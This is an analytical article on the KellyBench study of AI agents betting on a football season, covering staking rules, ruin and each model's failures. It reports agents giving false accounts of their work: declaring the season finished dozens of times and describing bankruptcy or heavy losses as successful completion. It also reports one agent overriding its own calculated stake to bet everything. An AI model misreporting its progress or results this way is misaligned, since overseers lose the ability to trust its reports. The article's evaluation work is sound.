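In its most profitable run, GPT-5.4 combined a random forest with a logistic regression, as Opus did in its own profitable run. GPT-5.4 bet much more aggressively, staking 8% of its bankroll every time, whereas Opus capped its bets at 8%.

The bankroll peaked at £496, more than double the starting £220. Then, between March and April, GPT-5.4 lost ten bets in a row. Each loss takes 8% of the bankroll, so ten in a row leave 43% of it (0.92¹⁰). Over 115 bets, GPT-5.4's average for a season, the chance of at least one such streak is about 11% at odds of 2.10 and about 88% at odds of 4.00, assuming the market's probabilities are right.

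What rescued the run was a bet of £8.64 on Arsenal v Aston Villa at odds of 10.0, presumably on Villa to win away. It returned £86.40. If the stake was 8% of the bankroll, GPT-5.4 had £108 at that moment, a drawdown of 78% from the peak. (Ten losses would only have taken £496 down to about £215, so the run must have lost ground on other bets as well.)

The run finished with £295. If this bet had lost, the run might have ended near £158, a loss of about 28%. GPT-5.4's stakes depended on its bankroll, which the win raised to about £186 and a defeat would have cut to about £99. The estimate assumes that later bets would have produced the same percentage growth from the lower figure. Subtracting the £86.40 from the final balance gives a rougher estimate of £209, a loss of about 5%, but it fits the staking rule less well because it assumes the same later bets for the same sums of money. Both estimates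 depend on the inferred £108.

GPT-5.4 ranks first only because it won this bet. Had it lost, its average over the five runs would have been about −16% on the first estimate and −20% on the second, behind Opus at −11.2%. Opus's average would also fall without its luckiest win, so this doesn't show that Opus should rank first. But the difference between the two averages is weak evidence of which model bets better.

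An 8% stake at odds of 10.0 is right under full Kelly only if the chance of winning is about 17%. The odds implied 10%, or about 9.5% without the bookmaker's margin. If the true chance was 12%, the bet was good, but the Kelly stake was 2.2%, or £2.40. Under a fixed-percentage rule, GPT-5.4 could stake 8% without estimating a chance anywhere near 17%. The bet won, but one win is almost no evidence of whether the stake was the right size.

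The final profit also doesn't show that the model had an edge. A bettor with no edge who stakes 8% of their bankroll on each of 115 bets at odds of 2.10 will make a profit of at least 34% about one time in ten. Longer odds would widen the range of results.

Other football betting results are similarly fragile. In *A market-initialised accelerated failure time model for in-play football forecasting*, a model that bet during 280 matches returned 1.4% with fixed-payout staking and 1.0% with Kelly. The fixed-payout return became negative when the six most profitable matches were removed, and the Kelly return became negative when only two were removed. One of the least accurate models in the comparison had the highest returns.

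### Switching between four betting rules

Grady and colleagues call GPT-5.4's worst run, at −32.9%, its most strategically sophisticated. In that run, GPT-5.4 wrote four betting rules, tracked each one's cumulative return, and bet by whichever had the highest. The researchers call this a "meta-rule bandit", after the problem of choosing among slot machines ("one-armed bandits") whose payouts are unknown.

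Returns over a few dozen bets give little evidence about which betting rule is best. At odds of 2.10, the profit on a £1 bet is either +£1.10 or −£1, with a standard deviation of about £1.05. After 25 bets, the average return has a standard error of 21 percentage points, while the real difference between two rules might be 5 points.

Suppose one rule really is 5 points better than another and the two pick different bets. The better rule is ahead only about 57% of the time after 25 bets each, and 63% after 100. Reaching 95% takes about 2,400 bets per rule, more than six seasons of betting on every Premier League match. Rules that often choose the same bets are easier to compare, but switching between them also makes less difference.

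Picking the rule with the best results so far can also mean picking the luckiest one. If all four rules lose 5% on average, the best of them after 25 bets each will typically show a return of about +16% by luck alone. A bettor who switches to it can still expect to lose 5% on the next bet. The experts' checklist for KellyBench includes an item on whether the agent corrects for this kind of false positive after trying several candidates.

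Using cumulative returns was better than using only the latest few weeks because the noise shrinks as bets accumulate, though a long record responds slowly if a rule stops working. Comparing the forecasts behind the rules by log loss, as GPT-5.4 did in its cautious run, would have been more informative. Log loss counts every match, including those without a bet, and a single longshot win cannot dominate the total.

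But switching may not have caused the loss. A bettor with no edge who places 115 bets at odds of 2.10 typically loses about 28% of their bankroll when staking 4% per bet, and about 36% when staking 5%. GPT-5.4's return of −32.9% is therefore ordinary for its usual stakes if it had no edge. If all four rules had a negative expected return, no method of choosing among them could be expected to make a profit. A fifth option of betting a penny, which has a return of almost zero, would have let GPT-5.4 effectively stop betting whenever all four rules were losing money.

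## Gemini 3.1 Pro: three bankruptcies and one profitable run

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the widest spread of results in KellyBench. One run gained 33.7%, another lost 63.6%, and three ended with nothing, for an average of −66.0%. It also bet more often than any other model, about 360 times per run. Its forecasting model and its staking changed from run to run:

| Return | Forecasting model | Betting and staking | Retrained? |
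|---|---|---|---|
| +33.7% | Two gradient-boosting classifiers | 5% of the Kelly stake, based on a fixed £200 | Daily |
| −63.6% | Random forest using only bookmakers' odds | An early flat bet of £100 | No |
| −100% | Elo ratings and logistic regression | No minimum edge; 13 bets on the second matchday | No |
| −100% | Gradient boosting on moving averages (by elimination) | Accepted edges down to −10% | No |
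| −100% | Random forest with nine inputs | Flat £10 | No |

### How a bankroll reaches zero

A bettor who always stakes a fixed fraction f of the bankroll, where f is less than 1, never reaches exactly zero. Thorp shows this for a coin-tossing game, where each loss multiplies the bankroll by 1 − f and so always leaves something. With 5% stakes, even 100 losses in a row would leave £1.30 of the original £220.

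This assumes that money is infinitely divisible. Thorp notes that ruin is always possible with a minimum bet, though its probability is negligible if the minimum is small compared with the starting bankroll. KellyBench requires only that a stake be above zero, and one Kimi K2.5 run placed bets of a tenth of a penny. An agent can therefore go broke only through the stakes it chooses. It might keep betting a fixed sum, or a minimum it set itself, until that sum is all it has left. It might also bet its whole bankroll in one day, either across several bets or on a single one.

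A bankroll can also become too small to recover even if it never reaches zero. Thorp gives the example of a coin that wins 53% of the time at even money, for which the Kelly stake is 6%. Even with this advantage, doubling the bankroll to recover from a 50% loss would take about 385 bets, which is longer than one of Gemini's seasons. Recovering from a 90% loss would take about 1,280.

Thorp also uses "ruin" for any bankroll that shrinks towards zero in the long run, such as when a bettor with no edge keeps staking a fixed share of their bankroll. KellyBench counts only a bankroll of exactly zero as ruin.

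### Thirteen bets on the second matchday

In one of the bankrupt runs, Gemini set no minimum edge for placing a bet. On the second matchday it staked 38% of its bankroll on thirteen bets at once. Grady and colleagues say the run then declined and could not recover.

The thirteen bets can't have bankrupted the run by themselves, because losing all of them would have left 62% of the bankroll. The average stake was 2.9%, which is less than quarter Kelly for a bet at odds of 2.10 with a 15.5% edge. Spreading the money also reduced the risk. If the market's probabilities are right, thirteen independent bets of this size at 2.10 hurt long-run growth about as much as a certain loss of 2.5% of the bankroll, compared with 10% for putting the whole 38% on one such bet.

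But Gemini's bets were not all independent. Only six matches took place that day, so at least one match must have had three or more bets on it. For two independent even-money bets, each with an advantage of m, Thorp's formula gives a stake of m/(1 + m²) on each. If m is 20%, each stake is 19.2%, slightly less than the 20% for a single bet. If the two bets always won or lost together, they would effectively be one bet, and the right stake on each would be 10%. For bets that often win together, such as a draw and under 2.5 goals, the right stake is between these two figures.

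The missing minimum edge was probably the bigger problem. The bookmaker's implied probabilities for the three results add up to about 105%, so a model whose probabilities add up to 100% can show a positive edge on at most two of them. It can also show one on either over or under 2.5 goals, but not both. That allows at most three favorable bets per match, or eighteen for the day. Gemini placed thirteen, so it either made most of the bets that could have been favorable under its model or made some that were unfavorable. Without a minimum, an edge of a fraction of a percent was enough to justify a bet, and an edge that small could easily be a forecasting error.

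An agent that calculates every stake from its balance at the start of the day can go bankrupt on simultaneous bets. Thirteen stakes of one thirteenth each, or 7.7%, look moderate individually but add up to the whole bankroll, so the agent would have nothing left if they all lost. If it instead calculated each stake from the money still available, thirteen losses would leave 35% of the bankroll. KellyBench makes this easy because it deducts each stake as soon as the agent places the bet and reports the remaining balance on request.

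Grady and colleagues don't describe how Gemini lost the last of its money in this run, but at some point it must have bet everything it had left.

### Accepting an expected loss of up to 10%

In another run that ended in bankruptcy, Gemini deliberately lowered its minimum edge to −10%, so it would accept bets on which it expected to lose up to 10p per £1 staked.

A threshold that low excludes very few bets. If the model's probabilities match the bookmaker's exactly, the bookmaker's margin gives every bet an edge of about −5%, so every bet passes. A bet would pass even if the model considered the outcome about 5% less likely than the bookmaker does. The Kelly stake on any bet with a negative edge is zero, so Gemini must have used some other rule to size these bets. Gemini may have loosened the threshold because it had to bet on every matchday, but a penny bet would have met that requirement.

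The number of bets matters a lot when they have negative edges. If the market's probabilities are correct, a bettor who stakes 5% of the bankroll at odds of 2.10 typically has £141 left after 115 bets, the average number GPT-5.4 placed in a season. After 360 bets, the bettor typically has £54, or £22 if every bet has an edge of −10%. These losses are severe, but they aren't ruin, so a large number of bad bets doesn't fully explain why the bankroll fell to zero.

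After going broke, Gemini got stuck in a loop that ran for 3,500 lines, repeatedly checking the fixtures and its empty account. It could not continue the season because each matchday requires a bet, and it had no money to place one.

### Flat £10 stakes

In the third bankrupt run, Gemini bet £10 every time. It had written code for the Kelly criterion but never ran it. It also never retrained its model, a random forest with nine inputs.

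A flat stake takes up more of the bankroll as losses mount. A £10 bet was 4.5% of Gemini's starting bankroll, but it would be 10% of £100 and half of £20. A simple random walk shows how dangerous this is. Suppose the £220 is split into 22 units of £10, and each bet has a 47.5% chance of winning one unit and a 52.5% chance of losing one. The bettor then loses an average of 5% of each stake, close to the cost of the margin in KellyBench. Suppose also that the bettor makes 360 independent bets, Gemini's average per run, and that each is settled before the next.

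The average loss over 360 bets would be 18 units, leaving only four. But the bettor must also avoid hitting zero along the way. Thorp gives a standard approximation for the chance that a random walk reaches a fixed level within a given number of steps. For a bankroll of b units, an average loss of c units per bet and n even-money bets, the chance of ruin is approximately

Φ((cn − b)/√n) + e^(2bc) Φ(−(cn + b)/√n),

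where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The first term is the chance that a bettor with unlimited credit would finish at or below zero. The second is the chance of reaching zero and then climbing back above it, which a real bettor cannot do. With b = 22, c = 0.05 and n = 360, the terms are 0.4165 and 0.1580, so the chance of ruin is about 57%. An exact calculation for the same random walk gives 58%.

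The next table uses the same approximation for other stakes, and for longer odds with the same 5% average loss.

| Flat stake | Units in £220 | Chance of ruin at odds of 2.00 | Chance of ruin at odds of 5.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| £5 | 44 | 13% | 39% |
| £10 | 22 | 57% | 71% |
| £20 | 11 | 83% | 86% |

A bettor who instead staked 4.5% of the current bankroll each time, starting with the same £10 bet, would typically have £67 left after the 360 even-money bets and could never reach exactly zero. Running the Kelly code could have protected Gemini in the same way, even with bad forecasts.

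Longer odds raise the risk in this table because the results vary more. *Ruin Probabilities for Strategies with Asymmetric Risk* (Whelan, 2025) finds that longer odds make ruin less likely in a losing game, but its bettor plays until going broke or tripling the money. That bettor stakes 1% of the initial bankroll each time and loses 1% of each stake on average. The chance of ruin falls from 98% at even money to 71% when a win pays twenty times the stake, because a few big wins can carry the bettor to the target. The Gemini example has no target and ends after 360 bets. Over such a short period, the extra variation mostly makes ruin happen sooner.

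Flat stakes can bankrupt even a bettor with an edge. By the classic formula Whelan gives, a bettor with 22 units and a 5% advantage at even money has an 11% chance of eventually going broke. About half of that risk falls within the first 360 bets.

The random walk is only a rough model of Gemini's run, because the odds varied and Gemini often placed several bets on the same day. The bankroll was also unlikely to stay a multiple of £10. Once the bankroll fell below £10, KellyBench would have rejected another £10 bet, so Gemini had to stake the remainder to reach zero. A penny bet would have kept the run going. Gemini then described the bankruptcy as having "successfully met the system's objective", although zero is the worst possible result under a logarithmic reward.

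### The profitable run and its fixed £200

In the run that gained 33.7%, Gemini retrained two classifiers every day and used what Grady and colleagues call 5% fractional Kelly sizing. This presumably means one twentieth of the full Kelly stake, since they list Kelly fractions of 0.05 to 0.10 for Gemini. (They also call this the best run in the benchmark, but their results table gives GPT-5.4's best run 34.1%.)

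An error in Gemini's staking code made it calculate every stake from a fixed bankroll of £200 instead of the actual balance. If the Kelly formula gave 20% for a bet, Gemini took one twentieth of that, 1%, and staked £2 however much money it had. At the final balance of £294, the stake should have been £2.94. If the balance had fallen to £50, £2 would have been four times the correct stake of 50p. The stakes still depended on the odds and the claimed edge, but they didn't grow after wins or shrink after losses, so Gemini lost the protection against reaching zero that proportional staking provides.

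Grady and colleagues point out that the error prevented compounding, in which earlier profits increase later stakes. The error probably cost Gemini little. Its £74 profit was 37% of the fixed £200. Placing the same bets in proportion to its live bankroll could have raised the profit to at most 45% (e^0.37 is about 1.45), for a final balance of £319.

The low Kelly fraction mattered more. A Kelly stake is always less than the whole bankroll, so one twentieth of a Kelly stake on a £200 base is always less than £10. Every bet in the profitable run was therefore smaller than every standard bet in the run with flat stakes. For the Burnley bet that cost Claude Opus 4.6 £17, the stake under this rule would have been £3.15 at the same claimed probability.

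A £74 profit is surprisingly large for such small stakes. If Gemini placed 360 bets averaging £2, it earned about 10% of the money it staked, while Thorp expected about 6% from a successful sports betting system. Gemini may have had a real edge, but it is at least as plausible that it got lucky on a few longshots.

### The run that used only bookmakers' odds

In the run that lost 63.6%, Gemini trained a random forest only on five columns of bookmakers' odds. Such a model could find a lasting bias in the odds, such as consistently overpriced longshots. Otherwise, it can at best reproduce the market's probabilities. Grady and colleagues say that its predictions added noise instead of useful information.

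Random forests estimate probabilities from similar past matches, so luck in those matches affects the estimate. If the home team has a true 45% chance of winning each of 100 similar matches, the share it wins will typically be about five percentage points too high or too low. At odds of 2.10, an estimate five points too high makes a bet with an expected loss of 5.5% look like one with an expected profit of 5%. If Gemini looked for bets by comparing its model's estimates with the odds, it would have picked out errors like this one.

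Early in the run, Gemini won a flat bet of £100, which was 45% of its starting bankroll. At odds of 2.10, a full Kelly bettor would stake that much only with a 71% chance of winning. One win was almost no evidence of whether the model had an edge. Gemini settled on its strategy on the second matchday and kept to it for the rest of the season.

Whelan finds that large stakes in a losing game give the bettor a better chance of reaching a target than small stakes do, which fits the older idea of "bold play". The strategy works only if the bettor stops on reaching the target. Gemini could have come close to stopping by switching to penny bets after its win, but it kept betting with a model that had no demonstrated edge and finished with £80.

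### Retraining or smaller stakes?

Grady and colleagues say Gemini's results show the importance of retraining. The one run that learned from new matches gained 33.7%, while the four that did not lost an average of 91%. But that average loss comes mostly from the three bankruptcies, and whether a bankroll can reach zero depends on the stakes, not on retraining.

Stake size alone could explain much of the gap. Suppose a bettor places 360 even-money bets and loses an average of 5% of each stake. With flat £2 stakes, the average loss is £36, or 16% of the starting bankroll, and bankruptcy is extremely unlikely. With flat £10 stakes, a bettor with the same forecasts goes bankrupt more often than not.

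Small stakes can't explain the profit, though. It required either an edge or luck, and retraining may have helped provide an edge. Daily updates let a model learn how a team is playing this season, which is especially useful for promoted clubs with little recent Premier League data. But this is only one run, and it also used a different type of model from three of the other four. Claude Opus 4.6's profitable run kept the same procedure all season. A fairer test would use both sets of forecasts to bet on the same matches, staking a flat £10 per bet with the retrained forecasts and a twentieth of Kelly with the unchanging ones.

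## GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5: diagnoses and staking code that were not used

GLM-5 lost 51.6% on average and Kimi K2.5 lost 89.6%. Both models often correctly diagnosed what was wrong with their betting, or wrote correct code for sizing bets, and then ignored the diagnosis or the code when they bet. Grady and colleagues found the same problem across the benchmark. In seven of the 25 runs, the agent wrote code for the Kelly criterion but never called it when betting. In nine, the agent set its stakes without Kelly or any other principled method.

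### GLM-5's three self-critiques

GLM-5's best run lost 14.3%. It rated teams with a Bradley–Terry model, which infers each side's strength from who beat whom, and forecast goals with the Poisson distribution. During the season it wrote three documents criticising its own forecasts. It blamed its losses on giving every match a 25% chance of a draw and on overrating home advantage, and also noted that it misjudged promoted teams. Grady and colleagues consider the diagnosis correct, but GLM-5 never corrected its forecasting model.

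A fixed draw rate of 25% is about right on average but wrong for many matches. Using it makes every draw priced above 4.00 look like a good bet. Bookmakers offer such odds mainly when one team is much stronger, which is when draws are least likely. For Burnley v Manchester City, with the draw at 5.50, the fixed rate would have shown an edge of 37.5%, although the market-implied chance of a draw was about 17%.

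In evenly matched games the fixed draw rate is too low, so the two teams' combined chance of winning is too high. Suppose the true chances are 28.8% for a draw and 45.2% for a home win, with odds of 2.10 on the home win. If the model overrates home advantage and gives the home team all 3.8 points missing from the draw, a bet with an expected loss of 5% appears to have an expected profit of 3%.

GLM-5 could have fixed this with the Poisson goal forecast it already had, which gives a chance of a draw for each match. If the teams' goals are independent and the forecast is 1.4 goals for one team and 1.2 for the other, the chance of a draw is 26%. With forecasts of 0.7 and 2.5, it is 15%.

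The evidence on home advantage was less clear. When its bankroll was about £97, GLM-5 wrote that home teams it had given a 40% chance of winning had won only about 30% of the time. If that covered 50 matches, luck alone would produce a shortfall this large about one time in ten. That might justify some caution about rebuilding the model, but the shortfall was also a reason to trust the model less. GLM-5 could have staked less or moved its probabilities towards those implied by the odds, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in its near-breakeven run.

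GLM-5 did raise the minimum edge it required for a bet after its bankroll fell to £93, and it finished with £189. Placing fewer bets reduces losses to the bookmaker's margin but can't double a bankroll, so the recovery also needed real edges or luck. A higher minimum doesn't remove the worst errors either. With a minimum edge of 20%, the fixed draw rate would still produce a bet on every draw priced above 4.80.

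In another run, GLM-5 found a strategy that had returned 2.62% on past matches and used it without testing it on held-out data. At odds of 2.10, a return that small would be two standard errors above zero only after about 6,400 bets, the equivalent of one bet on every Premier League match for 17 seasons.

### Skipping Luton but not Burnley

In the run that lost 62.1%, GLM-5 noticed on the first matchday that its data contained no Premier League matches for Luton Town, and sensibly concluded that the edge its model showed was an artefact. It wrote a rule to skip Luton's matches and followed it all season. But it kept making losing bets on Burnley and Sheffield United, even though it had noted that Burnley were also newly promoted.

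The three promoted clubs played in 108 of the season's 380 matches. Skipping Luton removed 38 of these, leaving 70. GLM-5's reason for the rule did not strictly apply to the other two clubs, which had played in the Premier League within the previous three seasons. But their Premier League results came from a different level of competition than their most recent season, and often from different players, so the model's edges on these clubs deserved similar suspicion.

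GLM-5 also doubted its model as a whole, a logistic regression that predicted the right result 50.5% of the time. On the first day, GLM-5 acknowledged that this was barely better than a simple baseline. This kind of accuracy measures only how often the result the model rates most likely happens. A model can predict many winners and still have no edge, because the bookmaker also knows who the favourites are. GLM-5 had no good evidence that it could beat the odds, so it should have staked only a penny. It later described a drawdown of 55% as a "successful completion".

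### From £464 to £155

One GLM-5 run did keep learning, retraining a random forest every matchday. It more than doubled its bankroll to £464 with several wins at long odds. Over the last fifteen matchdays it kept backing outsiders and lost all of its profit, finishing with £155, 29.7% below where it started.

If the whole fall happened in those fifteen matchdays, GLM-5 lost an average of 7% of its bankroll per matchday, so it must have been staking at least that much. In some of its runs, GLM-5 staked 5% on a bet. One bet of that size each matchday would have left £215 even if all fifteen had lost.

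Retraining kept the model's data up to date but did not stop it from overrating outsiders. Grady and colleagues found poorly calibrated probabilities for draws or longshots in 22 of the 25 runs. The peak of £464 may have hidden the problem, since a few longshot wins can raise a bankroll quickly whether or not the bettor has an edge. Stakes proportional to the bankroll also grow after such wins, so GLM-5 had the most money at risk when lucky results made its model look most accurate.

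### A ruin with quarter-Kelly stakes

GLM-5's bankrupt run combined a random forest with gradient boosting, staked quarter Kelly, and lasted until matchday 76 of 120. Grady and colleagues don't explain how it reached zero, which is puzzling because quarter Kelly never stakes as much as 25% of the bankroll on one bet. If GLM-5 calculated each stake from its balance at the start of the day, it would have needed at least five losing bets on the same matchday to lose everything.

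It could also have gone broke because its code set a minimum stake (a fixed stake probably bankrupted Gemini 3.1 Pro) or because it placed a bet outside its staking rule. Grady and colleagues mention that one GLM-5 run had a "context-window collapse", meaning trouble with the amount of text the model could keep in view, but don't say which run.

Disqualification is another possibility. KellyBench rejects commands that look like attempts to reach the internet, and after three attempts it disqualifies the agent and eliminates its bankroll. Some ordinary Python libraries can trigger the check. Grady and colleagues don't report this happening in any run, but a bankroll lost this way would not be evidence of how GLM-5 sized its bets.

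### Kimi K2.5's Kelly function and the £251 bet

Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct function for quarter-Kelly staking. The function takes a win probability, the decimal odds and the current bankroll, and calculates the full Kelly share from the standard formula. If that share is zero or negative, the function returns a stake of zero. Otherwise, it multiplies the share by the bankroll and by 0.25.

In the run whose code Grady and colleagues reproduce, Kimi never used this function to place a bet. It had built a forecasting model with eighteen inputs but did not run the script to make predictions with it. As its record of the season grew longer, Kimi began to send malformed commands. It sent a colon and an opening bracket to the sandbox about fifty times in a row. It noticed that the commands were returning nothing and wrote that it would try again properly, then sent the same characters. One malformed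 call reached the betting tool and placed £251, 98% of the bankroll, on Burnley v Luton.

The £251 stake was 98% of the bankroll, so Kimi had about £256 just before the bet, about 16% more than the £220 it started with. Kimi had never run its predictions, so this profit was not evidence of a good model. The quarter-Kelly function could not have produced the bet, since its largest possible stake on £256 is just under £64. Even under full Kelly, staking 98% at odds of 2.10 would require about a 99% chance of winning.

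The loss left about £5. The logarithmic reward for losing 98% of a bankroll is −3.9, equivalent to halving it between five and six times. Grady and colleagues report that the run ended in bankruptcy but do not say how the last £5 was lost.

They attribute the malformed commands to Kimi's difficulty with long histories. The software that serves the model may also have contributed. Moonshot AI publishes Kimi's weights, the numbers that define the model, so other companies can host it. The Kimi team's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports widespread differences between Moonshot's service and those of other hosts, and warns that tool errors compound in agents.

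vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* shows how large the effect can be. vLLM is a popular program for running language models, and an engineer used it to test an earlier Kimi K2 model. Only 218 of more than 1,200 expected tool calls worked, whereas Moonshot's service had completed 1,286 without a formatting error. vLLM was leaving out a marker that tells the model to begin its turn, and it was garbling some earlier messages. It also rejected some usable calls over small deviations in format. Fixing the main problems raised the number of successful calls more than fourfold.

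Those faults would probably have shown up early in a run, while Kimi's commands failed late. But the engineer also found that malformed calls could lead the model to produce more of them later in the conversation, which would fit a run that repeated the same fragment fifty times. Nobody has rerun the season with a different host to distinguish between the two explanations.

Using the function would have prevented the £251 bet but probably not a heavy loss. A bettor whose log loss was 0.080 worse than the market's, as Kimi's was, would estimate a 69% chance of winning on bets with a true chance of 50%. At odds of 1.90, quarter Kelly would stake about 8.8% of the bankroll on each bet. After 178 such bets, Kimi's average, the bettor would typically have £54 left. Kimi's three runs that avoided ruin finished with £49, £40 and £25.

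### A 62.3% win rate and an 89% loss

Another Kimi run won 62.3% of its bets, the highest share of any run in the benchmark. It used a Poisson model of expected goals and raised its bankroll to £374, a gain of 70%. It abandoned the model in mid-December. Malformed tool calls later ended its session, and it finished the season with £25.

A win rate doesn't show whether a bettor made money unless the odds are also known. A bettor who stakes the same amount each time and wins 62.3% of their bets breaks even at average odds of 1.61. At odds of 1.50 they lose 6.5% of the money they stake, and at 1.70 they make 5.9%. A bettor can also get a high win rate by backing favourites and still lose money. By the market's estimate, Manchester City had a 71% chance of winning at Burnley, so a bet on them at 1.33 had an expected loss of more than 5%.

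The size of the bets also matters. A bettor who wins six £5 bets and loses four £20 bets at odds of 2.00 has a 60% win rate but is £50 down. Kimi mostly chose its stakes ad hoc, so its winning and losing bets may have differed in size like this.

Grady and colleagues say the bankroll drained away through "forced minimum bets". The one-bet rule can't account for that, because a penny bet satisfies it. This run lost £349 from its peak, which would average £2.90 per matchday even over the whole season, and the fall took less than a season. Kimi, or code it had left running, must have staked far more than KellyBench required.

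### Declaring the season over

In eight of the 25 runs, the agent declared the task complete before the season ended. In one run, Kimi did so 39 times as its bankroll fell from £220 to £40. In another, the agent wrote six "final season summary" documents, the first with £149 left and the last with £35.

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), a study of how agents fail at long tasks, puts stopping too early and repeating a step endlessly in the same category. In both cases, the agent acts on an unchecked assumption about where it is in the task. Checking was easy in KellyBench, which reports the final result when the last matchday is over and lets an agent call up the next fixtures until then.

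The mistake itself probably cost little money. An agent that believes the season is over has no reason to bet, and not betting was the best policy for a model with forecasts as poor as Kimi's. In the run with six summaries, the bankroll hardly changed for about eighteen matchdays. Grady and colleagues say the agent placed no bets during this time and then resumed with stakes of a tenth of a penny. But KellyBench doesn't advance to the next matchday without a bet, so the agent must have placed token bets during this time, unless it was not moving through the season at all.

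Kimi lost its money in the run with 39 declarations because it kept betting between them. It had trained its model only once, on clubs' cumulative records from 1993 to 2023. The model used Sheffield United's win rate over all those years and calculated a 233% edge on the team when it was bottom of the league. If the odds were 8.00, the model gave Sheffield United a 42% chance of winning, and quarter Kelly would stake 8.3% of the bankroll. An edge that large should have led Kimi to look for an error in the model.

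### Going all in

Kimi's other bankrupt run was the most reckless of the ten. Early in the season, Kimi removed its minimum probability of winning, which let it bet on outcomes with less than a 30% chance. The Kelly criterion allows bets on longshots and keeps them small, but the same forecasting error inflates the estimated edge more at long odds. Overestimating a team's chance by five percentage points adds 10.5 points to the estimated edge at odds of 2.10 and 40 points at 8.00.

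Kimi then calculated a Kelly stake for what became its last bet, but overrode it and staked everything. The Kelly criterion calls for staking everything only when a win is certain. Grady and colleagues don't report Kimi's reason, though a bettor who has lost most of a bankroll may see an all-in bet as the only way back to a profit.

### Judgement, follow-through and tool use

Grady and colleagues call Kimi's failures mainly "infrastructural" rather than strategic. This fits the £251 bet but understates Kimi's other failures, since it also had the worst forecasts of the five models and went all in against its own calculation. The table sorts the main episodes by what went wrong. A failure of judgement is a bad decision about what to bet, a failure of follow-through is a correct diagnosis that the agent does not act on, and a failure of tool use is a command that does something the agent did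 not intend.

| Episode | Failure | Evidence about risk handling |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 kept its 25% draw rate | Follow-through | Some: it kept staking on forecasts it had called wrong |
| GLM-5 skipped only Luton | Follow-through | Some: it removed one source of false edges and left two |
| GLM-5 backed outsiders after reaching £464 | Judgement | Strong |
| GLM-5 reached zero with quarter Kelly | Unknown | None until the cause is known |
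| Kimi K2.5 accepted a 233% edge | Judgement | Strong |
| Kimi K2.5 staked £251 by accident | Tool use | Very little |
| Kimi K2.5 declared the season over 39 times | Tracking the task | Very little |
| Kimi K2.5 overrode its Kelly figure | Judgement | Strongest: it had a smaller stake in front of it |

Three of these ten runs ended in ruin, but only one clearly did so because the model decided to risk everything. Counting all three as reckless betting would overstate the evidence that the models are reckless. All three are still reasons not to trust either model with money, since an accidental bet loses as much as a deliberate one.

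Models also fail to act on their own conclusions in much simpler tasks, where broken tools are not the cause. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) tested Google's Gemma 2 27B on choosing among options with unknown payouts. The model calculated a score for each option from the option's results so far, plus a bonus if it had rarely been tried. In its reasoning, the model identified the best-scoring option 89% of the time, but it often picked a different one.

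*Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) finds that this gap between knowing and doing was the largest source of error for every strong system tested. Some systems failed to combine facts they had read correctly, while others followed irrelevant cues or chose the wrong next goal. GLM-5's treatment of promoted teams resembles a failure to combine facts, because it had identified both that Burnley was promoted and that promotion made its model unreliable.

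But that is only a guess from the written record. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) compares agents' beliefs with their moves in small grid worlds and concludes that some failures come from how agents turn information into action, not from missing information. Its measurements can show that a belief and an action don't match, but not why. KellyBench provides even less evidence. The software may have dropped GLM-5's critiques when it condensed the agent's history, or GLM-5 may still have had them in its context and ignored them.

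### Models dropped from the main results

The first version of KellyBench also included xAI's Grok 4.20 and Arcee AI's Trinity, with three runs each. Two of Trinity's runs placed no bets because the model failed to find the betting tools or call them correctly. Two of Grok's runs got stuck in loops and declared the task complete before the season ended, and the third went bankrupt. Grady and colleagues left both models out of the main results, along with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite Preview, a smaller Google model, because they could not reliably finish a season.

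Leaving them out makes the returns easier to interpret. A Trinity run that never bet still had its £220, which would put it ahead of every model's average in the main results even though it made no decisions about risk. But in 13 of the 25 remaining runs, the agent also failed at some point to call the betting tools correctly.

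## Human and fixed-rule bettors on the same season

The agents' losses could mean that they bet badly or that nobody could have made money at these odds. To find out which, Grady and colleagues had two people build betting strategies for the 2023–24 season and tested two fixed rules on it. One person, the "human quant", had two years' experience making football models. The other, the "AI researcher", had worked in deep learning for five years but was new to sports betting. Each had a week to build a forecasting model. One of the fixed rules bet on the forecasts of the Dixon–Coles model, a well-known method from the 1990s, and the other always staked 5% of the bankroll on the favourite.

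| Bettor | Return | Bets | Final bankroll | Average loss with no edge, at 2% stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human quant | +5.1% | 39 | £231 | 3.8% |
| AI researcher | −4.3% | 140 | £211 | 13.1% |
| GPT-5.4 (average) | −7.9% | 115 | £203 | 10.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (average) | −11.2% | 202 | £195 | 18.4% |
| Dixon–Coles model | −15.4% | 249 | £186 | 22.2% |

The last column is hypothetical, because Grady and colleagues don't say how much the two people or the Dixon–Coles bettor staked. It shows how much a bettor with no edge would lose on average to the bookmaker's margin by placing that many bets of 2% of the bankroll.

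Both human bettors finished ahead of every AI model's average. In Grady and colleagues' figures, the Dixon–Coles model beat three of the five AI models and finished behind GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They report the three-of-five result correctly in one part of the paper, but in another they write that Dixon–Coles outperformed all the AI models.

Only the human quant did better than a season of penny bets, which would have lost at most 0.5%. The comparison is also between single attempts by people and the agents' averages over five runs. Three of the agents' 25 runs made more than the quant's 5.1%, each making at least four times as much.

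### How the quant arrived at 39 bets

The quant designed about 260 features, which are model inputs calculated from the data, such as a team's average shots over its last five matches. The final model kept fewer than ten. In comments that Grady and colleagues reproduce, the quant says most of the difficulty was in finding features that gave a reliable edge over the market. Much of the work therefore went into the backtest, which meant deciding how to divide the past seasons, how strong the evidence for a feature had to be, and how to correct for having tried so many features.

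That correction matters a great deal with 260 candidates. If all of them were useless and the quant tested each at the usual 5% significance level, about 13 would pass by luck, more than the final model contained. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each feature would have to show a result with less than a 0.02% chance of arising by luck. (The quant doesn't name the corrections used.)

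A strict test also rejects some real edges. A feature whose true effect is two standard errors passes an ordinary 5% test about half the time but the Bonferroni version only about 4% of the time. The quant thought the edges available in public data were probably small, so the final model may well have left some out.

Even careful testing at first let through several features that worked for a few seasons and then failed in the final backtest. Grady and colleagues show a more extreme case from a separate exercise. A procedure added features that had improved forecasts on one set of matches, and all of them failed on later matches. The pandemic seasons made this problem worse because home advantage weakened without crowds.

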